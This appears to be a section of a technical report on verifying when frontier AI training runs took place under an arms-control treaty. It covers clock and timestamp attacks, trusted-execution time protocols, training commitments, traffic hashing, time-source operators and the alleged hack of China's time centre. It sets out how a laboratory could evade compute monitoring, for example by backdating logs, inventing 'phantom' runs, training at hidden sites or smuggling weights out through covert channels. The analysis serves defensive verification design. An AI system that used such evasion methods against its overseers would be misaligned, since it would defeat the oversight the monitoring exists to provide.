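A signed answer constrains the owner only if the program that checks it runs somewhere the owner cannot alter. Even then, the owner controls the cable and can delay the answer. Clients that use the Network Time Protocol (NTP), the usual way to set a clock over the internet, work out their error from four times. The client sends its request at $T_1$ and receives the reply at $T_4$, both by its own clock. The server receives the request at $T_2$ and replies at $T_3$, by the server's clock. The client then corrects its clock by

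$$\theta = \frac{(T_2 - T_1) + (T_3 - T_4)}{2}.$$

The formula is correct only if the request and the reply take equally long. If the operator delays the reply by $D$ seconds, $T_4$ rises by $D$ and $\theta$ falls by $D/2$, so the client's clock ends up $D/2$ seconds slow. Delaying the request makes the clock fast. Neither delay changes the content of a message, so every signature is still valid.

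A careful client can reject any reply that takes more than a second, which limits the error from one exchange to half a second. But the client measures that second with its own counter. An operator that can freeze the counter can hold a reply signed on 20 December until 9 January, and the client will accept it as fresh.

A common defence against delays is for the client to ask several time servers by different routes. According to Nasrullah and Anwar, this fails when a single device sits between the client and all the servers, and in a data centre the operator owns that device. They also cite a proof that a client can rule out delay attacks only if its messages take the shortest possible path, which the internet does not guarantee. The operator can falsify satellite time too, because anyone with access to a GPS receiver can replace its antenna with a cheap device that generates a false signal.

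### Protected programs with borrowed clocks

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's owner. Intel's SGX provides such areas, called enclaves, for individual programs. A verifier could run its own timekeeping program in an enclave inside the operator's data centre, and the operator should be unable to change the program.

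The enclave's time, however, comes from outside the protected area. The operating system can interrupt the program at any moment and for any length of time, and the program cannot measure on its own how long it was paused. Intel used to offer a trusted time function for enclaves but has deprecated it since 2020, according to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025).

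*Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) proposed a replacement in which three enclaves on a local network keep time for one another. Each enclave reads its processor's counter, and after an interruption it marks its time as doubtful and requests the time from another enclave. It contacts an outside time server only if all three have marked their time as doubtful at once. Each enclave also checks the counter's speed against the number of additions the processor completes, and shuts down if the two differ by more than 5%.

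In a 500-second test, Triad used about 307 million readings from the local counters, about 1,730 from other enclaves and one from the outside server. Average errors were below half a millisecond, but the largest single error was 28 milliseconds. Fernandez and colleagues did not test any attacks.

Bettinger and colleagues could not obtain the original code, so they wrote and published their own version and ran three enclaves and a time server on one 32-core machine. The check on the counter's speed worked well. In repeated trials, the processor completed about 632,000 steps in a fixed number of counter ticks. After they removed two outliers, the counts differed by at most ten.

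The attack exploited the way each enclave uses the time server's replies to calculate the number of ticks in a second. The operator cannot read those encrypted replies, but it can delay some of them. Delays of 100 milliseconds made the attacked enclave's clock lose 91 milliseconds every second in one version of the attack and gain 113 in another. The gain would add up to about 2.7 hours a day.

The attacked enclave's fast clock also moved the honest enclaves' clocks forward. When a Triad enclave asks another for the time, it adopts the answer if it is later than its own, so that its clock never runs backwards. All three therefore follow the fastest clock. The two honest enclaves jumped ahead by about 35 milliseconds when they first consulted the attacked one, then jumped again after later interruptions. The protocol does not limit how far ahead they can be moved this way.

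To backdate logs, the operator needs a slow clock, and a slow clock in one enclave does not spread to the others. When interruptions were frequent, the attacked enclave kept resetting its clock to its neighbours' time and never fell more than about 150 milliseconds behind. But the operator also controls the interruptions. On a processor core that the operating system mostly left alone, the enclave checked its time against the others only every few minutes and drifted almost freely in between. A clock that lost 91 milliseconds every second and was never corrected would take 220 days to fall 20 days behind, so the laboratory would have to start well before the deadline.

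### A redesign that needs honest neighbours

*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2026) then redesigned the protocol so that enclaves compare their clocks but never set them by one another. Each enclave measures its clock's speed against the time server over a longer period, about 100 seconds, and then makes only small corrections. It treats its own time as doubtful after about 1.5 seconds without an interruption, so the operator cannot keep it isolated by not interrupting it. Before it gives out a time again, it must agree with the time server and with enough other enclaves, and they must agree with it.

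The team compared the two protocols, using one hostile host out of three for the attack:

| Test | Triad | TriHaRd |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, one machine | Drifted by hundreds of microseconds a second or more | Stayed within 50 microseconds |
| No attack, several machines | Off by tens of milliseconds, or by seconds | Stayed within 1 millisecond |
| Hostile host slows its clock | Lost 93 milliseconds a second | Stayed within 130 microseconds |

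Under attack, the hostile host's enclave could provide timestamps only 60% of the time, compared with 99.98% for the enclaves on honest hosts. When the hostile host tried to make the clock run fast, its enclave stopped providing timestamps. These are good results, though the team tested its redesign only against attacks it had devised, on a single machine.

TriHaRd tolerates hostile hosts only if they are a minority, such as one in three or two in five. In the laboratory's data centre, the laboratory runs every host. The protocol would therefore protect a verifier only if most of the machines in the group belonged to somebody else. Both designs also assume that the attacker wants the service to stay available, but an operator near a deadline might prefer to have no timestamps and blame a fault.

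### Protected counters in current processors

Newer server processors can protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system and its counter. Intel (2025) describes this for TDX, its version of the technology. The counter starts at zero when the host (the operator's own software) creates the virtual machine, and after that it only increases. The host chooses the counter's nominal frequency at the start, and Nakajima, an Intel engineer, explained on a Linux mailing list that the host cannot change the scaling later. If the host pauses the virtual machine and shifts the counter to hide the gap, the processor reports an error when the machine resumes, according to Bettinger and colleagues.

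AMD's equivalent is Secure TSC. *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests* (Dadhania, 2023) explains that the feature can prevent a malicious hypervisor from making time seem to run backwards or race ahead. A change to Linux, *x86/sev* (Dadhania, 2025), makes a protected virtual machine shut down if the hypervisor intercepts the machine's readings of the counter.

These counters would let a program detect that a signed reply had been held back. If the program requested the time on 20 December and received the reply on 9 January, it would count 20 days of ticks in between and reject the reply.

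A virtual machine still cannot tell the date from a count of ticks alone. Intel's processor can also pass it a calendar time, but the processor calculates that time from what the host supplied, and Intel warns that the virtual machine must treat it as "untrusted and insecure". Every new virtual machine therefore has to get the date from outside before it can use its counter to date events.

A clock's speed can be wrong too. In another *x86/sev* patch, Dadhania dealt with an innocent case in which the frequency reported to AMD virtual machines was typically about 0.2% off the real one, an error of nearly three minutes a day. A deliberate error is harder to rule out, because the owner has physical access to the hardware. Nakajima relied on hardware validation for the accuracy of the underlying frequency, but that presumably does not cover an owner who later tampers with the crystal. Researchers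 are also still finding attacks on these protected environments.

Nasrullah and Anwar propose adding a counter that no software can write to, with a separate processor to synchronise it. This would prevent the operator's software from changing the clock, but the processor would still receive the time through the operator's network cable or antenna.

### How much error drift can explain

An honest clock is always slightly wrong, so a verifier needs to know how large an innocent error can be. Ladd and Dansarie give a bound in their Roughtime draft. Suppose a client has compared its clock with a server and found it $\delta$ seconds ahead, with a measurement error of at most $\sigma$. If the clock's speed is wrong by at most a fraction $\varphi$, then $d$ seconds after the comparison, when the clock shows $t$, the true time $T$ satisfies

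$$t - \delta - \sigma - d\varphi \;<\; T \;<\; t - \delta + \sigma + d\varphi.$$

Take a clock with an error of at most 50 parts per million that the operator checks once a day. Just before the next check, drift can account for

$$d\varphi = 86{,}400 \times 0.00005 = 4.32 \text{ seconds},$$

plus the measurement error. With a Roughtime server that states a radius of three seconds, the total is a little over seven seconds. At the same rate, a clock that nobody ever corrected would need almost 1,100 years to drift by 20 days. If the laboratory's clocks are 20 days behind, drift is not the reason.

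The answer depends heavily on the clock's drift rate, $\varphi$. NTP's standard allows 15 parts per million, or 1.3 seconds a day, whereas Nasrullah and Anwar estimate that cheap crystals can be off by several minutes a day. A treaty would have to set $\varphi$ for each type of equipment and test it.

The bound fails if the owner controls the clock's frequency, because the owner then chooses $\varphi$. The slowed Triad clock was wrong by 91,000 parts per million, about 1,800 times the figure in the example. Some designs take their time from a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip. Bettinger and colleagues point out that an owner can configure the chip's clock to run up to 32.5% fast or slow, an error of nearly eight hours a day.

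### What internal clocks can still prove

Financial regulators rely on firms' own clocks. Since 2018, EU rules have required trading venues and their members to keep their business clocks traceable to UTC and to document how they do it. For the fastest kinds of trading, the clocks may differ from UTC by at most 100 microseconds. But both parties to a trade keep records, and usually an exchange does too, so a firm that shifted its clock by a day would contradict records held by others. A training run has no counterparty whose records could reveal a shifted clock in this way.

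A treaty should therefore treat internal clock readings as the operator's claims and use outside evidence to date events. The readings are still worth collecting because they order thousands of events between one outside timestamp and the next, and a verifier can check them against those timestamps. If the verifier receives two log heads 24 hours apart and the operator's clock has advanced by only 21 hours and 49 minutes, the clock is running as slowly as the attacked one in the Triad test.

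The verifier can also compare the timestamp of the newest entry under each log head with the time the head arrived. With the clock in the example, the two should differ by a few seconds, plus the time it takes to send the head. A larger gap may have an innocent cause, such as a server that restarted with the wrong date, so the treaty should require operators to record every clock correction and its size. An operator that corrects a clock by 20 days would then have to explain it at once, while inspectors can still examine the machine.

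## How can a date be tied to the computation and not only to the record?

The laboratory could stamp a start entry, a training plan and the model's starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts, initially random) on 20 December 2027 and receive genuine tokens even if it did not begin the run until 9 January.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) design a system that lets a developer prove facts about a training run without revealing the model. The developer starts by publishing a hash of the model's design, training data and starting weights. They write that this hash alone has "no tie to physical work".

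Stamping is also easy to do in bulk. A laboratory that doesn't yet know which run it will want can write a thousand plans in December, for models of different sizes, and put them all under one Merkle root. In January it can reveal one plan and its path to the root without revealing anything about the other 999. Sending every log head to the verifier doesn't prevent this, because all the plans share one head. Operators would have to submit each plan separately, with the chips and weeks reserved for it, so that the verifier could see a thousand plans assigned to the same chips.

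Inventing a log takes more work, because the laboratory has to write up a run that never happened, with steadily improving test results and checkpoints full of made-up numbers, and get a timestamp token for each day's log head. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call such runs "phantom computations". The laboratory writes all the records, so they can agree with one another perfectly, and somebody has to test their contents.

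### Fresh inputs and stamped outputs

It helps to stamp something that nobody could have without doing the computation. Trained weights qualify, because the only practical way to find them is to train the model. A fresh value and a stamp can then bound the date from both sides, as they do for a record. If the training used an unpredictable value that the verifier released at $t_0$, and the hash of the weights reached an outsider at $t_1$, every step that depends on the value satisfies

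$$t_0 \;\le\; t_{\text{computation}} \;\le\; t_1.$$

These bounds apply to the chips' computation, provided someone can later verify that the declared training produces those weights from that input.

The fresh value has to affect the training. If the operator merely hashes it together with the weights, the result proves that the operator held the weights after $t_0$, but they could be a year old. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the value into the training with a "genesis proof" at the start of a run:

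1. The developer publishes the hash of its design, data and starting weights.
2. The auditor chooses random positions in the dataset.
3. The developer trains the model for one step on the examples at those positions.
4. The developer proves that the examples came from the dataset and that the step followed the declared design. The new weights become the first link of a hash chain.

The developer could not have computed this step in advance, because it did not know which examples the auditor would choose. But it could do this one step in December and then stop. A treaty could therefore require a new challenge every hour, in which a new value from the verifier or a random beacon sets the order of the next hour's training data. Developers usually shuffle their data anyway, so this should not harm the model.

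### Hashing the traffic on the cables

A verifier can also collect evidence from the cables instead of the operator's software. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world. A processor trusted by the verifier hashes the contents of the traffic and sends out only the hashes, while the operator stores the data.

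Later the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator brings the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and compares the results. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false, $k$ random checks find at least one with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports one record in a thousand.

The hashes leave the gateway without timestamps. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, explains that the last digits of a precise timestamp could carry secret information out of the building. Instead, the operator and the verifier each use their own clock to record when a hash arrives, so neither has to trust the other's. If the laboratory trains in January, it cannot add hashes of that traffic to the list the verifier received in December.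 To convince other governments of its arrival times, the verifier can have outside authorities timestamp the list every day.

The operator needs to be sure that only hashes reach the verifier. An optical splitter, which at its simplest is two glass fibres fused together, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own stored traffic and compares them with that copy. The splitter contains no electronics, so both sides can inspect it with a microscope.

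A malicious hash processor could still signal to the verifier through tiny variations in timing or in the light itself. The hashes therefore pass through a second device, which the operator controls. It converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends the hashes on in batches or at random moments. Another splitter lets the verifier's processor check that the operator has not altered the hashes.

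This deliberate re-timing costs some precision. If one hash covers $g$ seconds of traffic and the operator may hold it for at most $D$ seconds, a hash that arrives at time $t$ covers traffic that passed between

$$t-g-D \quad\text{and}\quad t,$$

ignoring the time the signal spends in the cable. Holding a hash back makes the traffic look later than it was, never earlier, so re-timing is no use for backdating. It could help an operator at the end of a moratorium, which is a reason to cap $D$. Cankaya and colleagues use a window of 10 milliseconds as an example for the data centre's ordinary traffic, but give no figure for the link that carries the hashes. Even a minute would hardly matter for a training run. The choice of $g$ could matter more, because a hash that covers a month of traffic dates it only to within a month.

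If the operator cuts the link, the verifier notices that the hashes have stopped. To hide something, the operator therefore has to make the verifier's own hardware produce plausible hashes, which is much harder than switching it off.

A gateway at the edge of the building can record little of a training run beyond the data that goes in beforehand and the model that comes out. Cankaya and colleagues designed theirs mainly for data centres that answer users' requests, and it has not yet been tested on hardware. Dating the training itself requires taps inside the building, where the servers exchange results at every step. Baker and colleagues consider taps between servers feasible, at around 100 gigabytes a second, but expect great difficulty with taps between individual chips or between a chip and its memory, where rates reach terabytes a second. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose hashing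 the traffic between servers, which would also let an auditor count the exchanges and notice if the developer trained for more steps than it declared.

### Commitments during the run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that the chips record the state of the training. Built-in software pauses a chip at random moments and hashes the part of the model in its memory. If the timing were predictable, the operator could swap in fake weights just before each snapshot. The chip either stores the hash or signs it, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and waits for an acknowledgement before resuming. Sending is better for dating because a stored hash has no outside evidence of its age. Shavit's example assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, which would still produce 5,000 a day from 50,000 chips.

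For every snapshot that inspectors choose, the operator has to supply a transcript of the training that led to it, including the settings, the data in order and intermediate checkpoints. The inspectors re-run short segments to test it. Shavit adds two precautions that bear on dates:

- The chip logs a hash of the plan before any snapshot, so the operator cannot write a plan afterwards to fit the weights.
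- The starting weights must come from a public random-number generator and a short seed. Otherwise an operator could train a model secretly during a moratorium, then present the half-trained weights as the starting point of a new, lawful run.

Shavit built on the re-running method, although researchers had already forged transcripts that passed it, and left a provably secure version as an open problem.

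More recent designs differ in how often the operator commits to its work, and more frequent commitments allow closer dating. In *OVIG* (2026), the trainer posts its commitment after training ends, which shows only that the run was over by then. *SciCheck* (2026) requires a commitment at the end of each epoch (a full pass through the training data), and *Training Witnesses* (2026) records every step and occasionally replays one to check it.

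The operator must also not know in advance which parts the verifier will re-run; otherwise, it could do only those parts honestly. *SciCheck* chooses them using randomness that appears after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the auditor choose a secret seed before training, publish its hash, and reveal the seed only after signing the end of the record. For long runs, they describe a variant that divides the record into windows. A signed or timestamped certificate freezes each window when it ends. The developer must then answer the auditor's questions by a deadline, and a late answer counts as non-compliance.

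They estimated in June 2026 that a deployable proof of concept of their full system would take about 36 months, putting it well past the invented treaty's deadline. It covers only the basic first phase of training for one common type of model, and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. They put the extra cost at about 2–10% of the training budget, mostly for making the chips' computations exactly repeatable.

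The proofs are the most uncertain part. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving a single fine-tuning step (a small adjustment to a finished model) takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid much of this extra time by proving only sampled parts of the run. A treaty could instead have the samples re-run in a facility that both sides trust.

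### A run with 278 commitments

Suppose the laboratory's January run is larger than in the earlier example, at $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, and uses 50,000 chips that each do $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second. It takes

$$\frac{2\times10^{25}}{50{,}000\times4\times10^{14}} = 10^6 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 11.6 days. With a commitment every hour, and a final one for the last part of an hour, that makes 278.

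If the run begins at midnight on 9 January, the last commitment arrives on the afternoon of 20 January. To backdate the run by 20 days, into December, the laboratory would have to falsify the dates of all 278 commitments, but the verifier has already recorded when each one arrived. If the verifier's hourly values set the order of the training data, the weights also depend on values that did not exist in December.

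The laboratory could instead send 278 invented commitments on time, starting on 20 December. It would then have to produce weights that match a commitment and that lead to the next one when the verifier re-runs the training. If all the commitments are invented, a single check would expose the fraud. If only a tenth are invented and the rest are honest, 30 random checks would miss the false part about 4% of the time. Re-running 30 whole hours would take 11% as much computation as the run itself, so the verifier would do better to check a few steps at a time.

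In the earlier example, the easiest way to lie was to do a trivial amount of training in December and the real work later. Hourly commitments make this visible because the verifier would see one real hour of training, which is $7.2\times10^{22}$ FLOP or 0.36% of the run, followed by a gap of almost three weeks.

The operator has to keep the weights until the verifier finishes its checks. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, so 278 copies would need about 225 terabytes. The optimiser's state, which the training software also needs to resume, would add more. That is little storage for a data centre of this size.

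### Dates that the chips rule out

Some dates are impossible whatever the log contains. A run of $C$ operations on $N$ chips with a peak speed of $r$ must satisfy

$$t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{start}} \;\ge\; \frac{C}{N r}.$$

At the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations a second, the example run needs at least 4.7 days, even if no chip waits for data. Suppose a treaty exempts models that were complete by the end of December, and the laboratory claims to have trained this one from 28 to 31 December. In four days its chips could do at most $1.7\times10^{25}$ FLOP, so the claim is false. To finish by the end of December, the run must have started by 07:39 on 27 December at peak speed, or by 10:13 on 20 December at the laboratory's usual speed. A start between those times is possible, but the laboratory would have to explain how its chips ran faster than usual.

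The verifier has to use the chips' peak speed at the numerical precision of the computation, because these chips compute faster with less precise numbers. It also needs to know how many chips the laboratory had, including any at other sites.

Other work on the same chips can narrow the possible dates further. Between 10:13 on 20 December and the end of the year, 50,000 chips provide 13.9 million chip-hours. The run needs at least 5.6 million of them at peak speed, which leaves at most 8.3 million for other jobs. If re-runs and dated traffic confirm that other jobs used more than that, the run cannot have taken place there in that period. The check can only rule a period out, because idle chips in December are no evidence that the laboratory trained anything on them.

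### Evidence of age in the model itself

Nuclear inspectors can sometimes date a process from the material it leaves behind. In 1992, North Korea declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single campaign in 1990. The agency's inspectors took samples at the site. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years, and chemical separation removes the americium, so the build-up starts again from zero. After $t$ years the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is approximately

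$$R = e^{\lambda t}-1, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{14.3} \approx 0.048 \text{ per year}.$$

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 reaches about 5% one year after the plutonium is separated and 10% after two. Samples from a single campaign should give the same age, but the IAEA's results pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The samples disproved North Korea's declaration of a single campaign but did not show how much plutonium it had. The agency then asked to inspect two sites suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

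Model weights do not decay, and a copy made today is identical to the original, so they show no physical signs of age. The closest substitute is the information the model has learned. If it can name the winner of an unpredictable contest held on 5 January without using search tools, some of its training took place after that contest. But a model that has learned nothing about January may still have trained that month on older data, so an operator that plans to backdate a run can leave recent material out.

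Studies of training cut-offs, the dates at which models' knowledge ends, also show how imprecise the method is. *Dated Data* (2024) measured how well models predict successive versions of the same documents and took the date of the best-predicted version as the effective cut-off. This date often differed sharply from the one the developer reported, partly because recent web archives contain many older pages and partly because developers fail to remove all duplicates from their data.

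*LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated models' knowledge cut-offs by asking them about dated facts. It put the cut-off of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at September 2023, while OpenAI had declared July 2024. The model gave September 2021 when asked for its cut-off. With an error of ten months, this method is far too imprecise to settle a dispute about 20 days.

A model's knowledge of a few unpredictable facts from after the deadline is stronger evidence than an estimated cut-off. But a lawful older model could have learned those facts through later training, since the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows limited updates to existing models. The verifier would have to test a copy of the weights from before the update, and would need a hash received before the deadline to know that the copy is genuine.

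### Hidden sites, imported results and false alarms

Taps and commitments cover only the chips that the verifier knows about. Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared chips outside the scope of their design. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that snapshots require. A laboratory could train a model at a hidden site after monitoring begins and claim that the model is older. A treaty can block that claim by exempting only models and unfinished runs whose current weights the operator hashed and registered with the verifier by the deadline. This would not stop the hidden training itself.

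A hidden site could also do the training and send the results into the monitored data centre, whose chips would then be free for other work. The gateway does not prevent this, because it does not limit what operators can hide in incoming data. Hourly challenges do not prevent it either, because the operator can pass each value on to the hidden site. The date would still be right, because the computation happened within that hour, but the location would be wrong. Training done months earlier would fail the challenges, because its results could not depend on the new values.

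An operator could also sneak results out by hiding them in the answers a cluster produces. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could hide up to 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Someone could then present a secretly trained model elsewhere with an invented history.

Honest operators will sometimes fail a check because chips occasionally return a wrong number without warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of ten million chip-hours, which would mean about 140 to 1,400 in the example run. If these fall at random and each one changes the weights, 39% to 99% of the hourly segments would contain at least one, and an exact re-run of those segments would not match. This is another reason to check a few steps at a time. *SciCheck* accepts small differences, measured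 against how far the weights moved during the segment, but any tolerance also gives a forger some leeway.

Cankaya points out that the verifier cannot tell from a mismatch alone what caused it. If operators can blame every mismatch on a fault, the checks deter nobody, but treating every fault as a violation would soon make the agreement collapse. The parties would need to measure the normal error rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate anything above it. Meanwhile, the verifier can still use the arrival times, because a silent error on a chip changes what a commitment contains but not when it arrives.

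## Who should operate the time sources under a treaty?

A government will believe an arrival time only if it trusts whoever recorded that time. A treaty between rivals therefore has to name the bodies whose timestamps count, and some of those bodies will belong to one side or the other.

### How laboratories make world time

UTC combines data from some 450 atomic clocks at about 85 laboratories, so no single clock shows it, according to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris (BIPM, 2024). Each laboratory keeps its own version of UTC and sends it out live by radio or over the internet. The goal is to keep each version within 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) of true UTC, according to the UN agency for telecommunications (ITU, 2003).

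Collini, in *How UTC is computed*, describes how BIPM works out true UTC afterwards, once a month:

1. By the 4th, the laboratories send in the previous month's clock readings, together with measurements that compare their clocks with those elsewhere, mostly by satellite.
2. BIPM's staff look for gaps and jumps. They typically have to remind 10 to 15 laboratories to send missing data.
3. Around the 8th or 9th, a program combines the clocks into one average. It gives more weight to clocks whose behaviour it can predict well, but caps the weight of any single clock. It excludes about 1% of clocks for behaving strangely.
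4. From the 10th, BIPM publishes a bulletin, Circular T, which lists how far each laboratory was from UTC at five-day intervals.

The bulletin has appeared without interruption since March 1988, according to BIPM's *Circular T*. BIPM also issues a faster version every Wednesday, with daily values.

This routine would expose a time laboratory that set its clock back. If a laboratory's version of UTC jumps, all its atomic clocks seem to jump with it, so BIPM can distinguish this from a fault in one clock. BIPM's system cannot process data from a laboratory that is more than a few hundred microseconds off. The hypothetical AI laboratory needs a shift of 20 days, which is about 17 trillion times the 100-nanosecond goal.

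A time laboratory can backdate a record without changing its clock, for example by signing a token on 9 January that is dated 20 December. Circular T would not reveal this because it only compares clocks. The United States and China already agree on the time far more precisely than a treaty needs, but they have much less reason to believe each other's signed statements about when a record arrived.

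### China's accusation over its time centre

On 19 October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, of hacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), the centre generates Beijing Time and supplies data for UTC.

According to Cui (2025), in *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time*, the NSA began in March 2022 by exploiting a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service. Huanqiu's *铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布* reprints a more detailed analysis by China's computer emergency response team, which alleges that the intruders spied on the phones of more than ten employees and took the login for an office computer from a network administrator's phone. Between April and August 2023 they logged in to that computer more than 80 times. They then used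 42 hacking tools to move through the centre's network, steal data and try to attack its ground-based timing system.

Despite Cui's headline, neither account describes anyone changing the time.

The United States has neither admitted nor denied the attack. In an email, its embassy discussed Chinese cyberattacks but did not address the allegation, according to Fortune's *China says the U.S. used dozens of ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025). The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* quotes an NSA official as saying that the agency "does not confirm nor deny" such allegations. The Record also found no support for the claim from China's allies or private security companies. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry repeated the accusation in August 2026 and complained that the United States had never responded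 to it.

Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the attack happened, but the episode matters for a treaty either way. If it did happen, a rival got into the network of a body that might one day sign timestamps. An intruder who wanted to forge dates would look for the signing key rather than alter the clock, so BIPM's monthly clock comparison would not reveal the theft. If it did not happen, the episode still shows how a government might disown an inconvenient timestamp. For example, China could correctly timestamp an American record in December, then claim in March that its signing key had been stolen.

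Having each source publish its log head daily would limit this excuse, because a later claim of theft could not cast doubt on a stamp the source had already listed without dispute.

### What each operator could do

A timestamp is most convincing when it goes against the interests of whoever signed it. In the invented case, suppose the AI laboratory is American and China is the rival. An American time laboratory would have a motive to backdate the start of the run to December, but a Chinese one would not, so a Chinese stamp dated 20 December would be the best evidence the AI laboratory could have. The Chinese time laboratory would instead have a motive to refuse the stamp or delay it until after the deadline.

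These motives are reversed when a moratorium ends, and China might then want lawful January work to look like December's.

People can also distrust a state's time source even when it is honest. NIST had endorsed a random-number generator that many experts suspected of containing an NSA back door. Syta and colleagues recount that sceptics later nicknamed NIST's random beacon the "NSANIST" beacon.

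Neutral states have less reason than the two rivals to lie about the time, and many of the 85 or so laboratories that contribute to UTC are in countries other than the rivals. These laboratories have the clocks but would need to set up a signing service. A small country may depend on one of the rivals for trade or defence, which could expose it to political pressure.

An international agency could employ staff from both sides and let them watch each other. BIPM's expertise makes it the obvious candidate, but it compares clocks after the fact, so this would be a quite different job. If the agency held a single key, one infiltrator might be able to backdate a record. A dispute among its members over money or staff could also stop the service.

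Private companies risk losing customers if they issue false timestamps, and some face legal liability. But hackers have stolen keys from commercial certificate authorities such as DigiNotar and used them to impersonate popular websites, according to Syta and colleagues. Companies also operate under some state's laws, and that state can secretly pressure them. A treaty should therefore count a company as one of its home state's time sources, even if its owners say it is independent.

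Navigation satellites broadcast predictions of UTC, and BIPM reports how close they are to UTC. The bodies that sign timestamps can set their clocks by these broadcasts. The satellites cannot replace those bodies, because they receive no hashes from operators and so cannot confirm that a record existed.

A public blockchain such as Bitcoin has no owner who could be ordered to stamp a record falsely. Its block times can be a few hours off, so they can't reliably date a record made near midnight on the last day, but they are precise enough to expose a shift of 20 days. It would make a good backstop for the other sources.

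The table compares these operators from the point of view of an AI laboratory that must prove it began before a deadline. The last row covers a party that only notes when records reach it.

| Operator | Power to backdate | Power to refuse or delay | Likely attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored state's time laboratory | Yes, with a motive | Yes, without a motive | A rival steals the key to discredit its stamps |
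| Rival's time laboratory | Yes, without a motive | Yes, with a motive | The monitored state steals the key to forge stamps |
| Neutral state's time laboratory | Yes, if bribed or pressed | Yes, if bribed or pressed | Key theft or political pressure by either rival |
| International agency | Yes, if insiders control the key | Yes, if its members fall out | Infiltration of its staff |
| Private company | Yes, if its home state insists | Yes, if its home state insists | Hacking, bribery or a secret order |
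| Satellite system | None, as it receives no records | Can switch off or degrade the signal | False signals near the receiver |
| Public blockchain | A few hours at most | Only a majority of miners | Cutting the operator's connection |
| Recipient's own receipt times | Yes, in its own files | Can claim that nothing arrived | Altering the files |

### Why a private receipt convinces only the recipient

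If a Chinese verifier receives a log head at noon on 20 December, it knows the time from its own clock and needs no other evidence. But to Brazil or India, the verifier's record of that time is only an entry in a file that China controls and could have written at any time, just as the AI laboratory could have written its own log at any time. If the two files disagree, a third state has no way to choose between them.

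The operator and the verifier can record when a log head was delivered by both signing the same statement at delivery. The operator signs the log head together with the time of sending. The verifier checks that time against its own clock, adds its signature and returns a copy. If the operator writes 20 December on a log head that it sends on 9 January, the verifier refuses to sign.

A third state can rely on the result because each rival has signed a date that the other would have contested if it were false. To backdate such a receipt, both governments would have to cooperate or someone would have to steal a key. The exchange takes almost no resources and needs no outside authority. But the verifier can easily cause trouble by not sending the operator a receipt.

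### When a rival delays its stamps

Suppose the AI laboratory begins its run on 20 December and sends the log head to a Chinese time source the same day. The source waits until 2 January and then signs it with the correct time. This stamp is true, because the log head did exist by 2 January, so it contradicts no other server's answer and nobody could use it to make a Roughtime malfeasance report. But it does not show that the run began before the deadline, and China can blame a broken cable for the delay.

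The operator can protect itself against a delay by any one time source by sending every log head to several at once, provided the treaty does not require all of them to sign.

Batching makes selective delay harder. In the timestamping prototype by Syta and colleagues, a lead server collects all the hashes that arrive within ten seconds into a Merkle tree, and the witnesses sign only the root. If American and Chinese records share a tree, a Chinese witness cannot delay an American record without also delaying the Chinese records in it.

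The lead server could still leave out a hash, so the rivals should take turns running it. The prototype can also accept hashes through any witness, which passes them to the lead server. An American operator could then submit its hashes to an American witness, which would detect if the lead server left them out.

Each joint signature in this system also lists the witnesses that were missing. Over a year, these lists would show whether China's witnesses were absent unusually often when American operators had deadlines to meet. They would not show why, because a witness that refuses to sign looks the same as one that has crashed or been cut off. A treaty could set a limit on absences and treat anything above it as a breach in itself. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar rule for monitored parties, whose refusal to cooperate with verification could count as a procedural violation.

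### How many sources must agree

Suppose a treaty names $n$ sources and the operator sends each log head to all of them. The verifier sorts their stamps from earliest to latest and puts any source that has not answered at the end. It then accepts that the record existed by the time on the $k$-th stamp:

$$t_{\text{record}} \le t_{(k)}$$

To make this time too early, $k$ sources have to backdate their stamps. To make it too late, $n-k+1$ sources have to delay or refuse, because that leaves only $k-1$ to answer on time.

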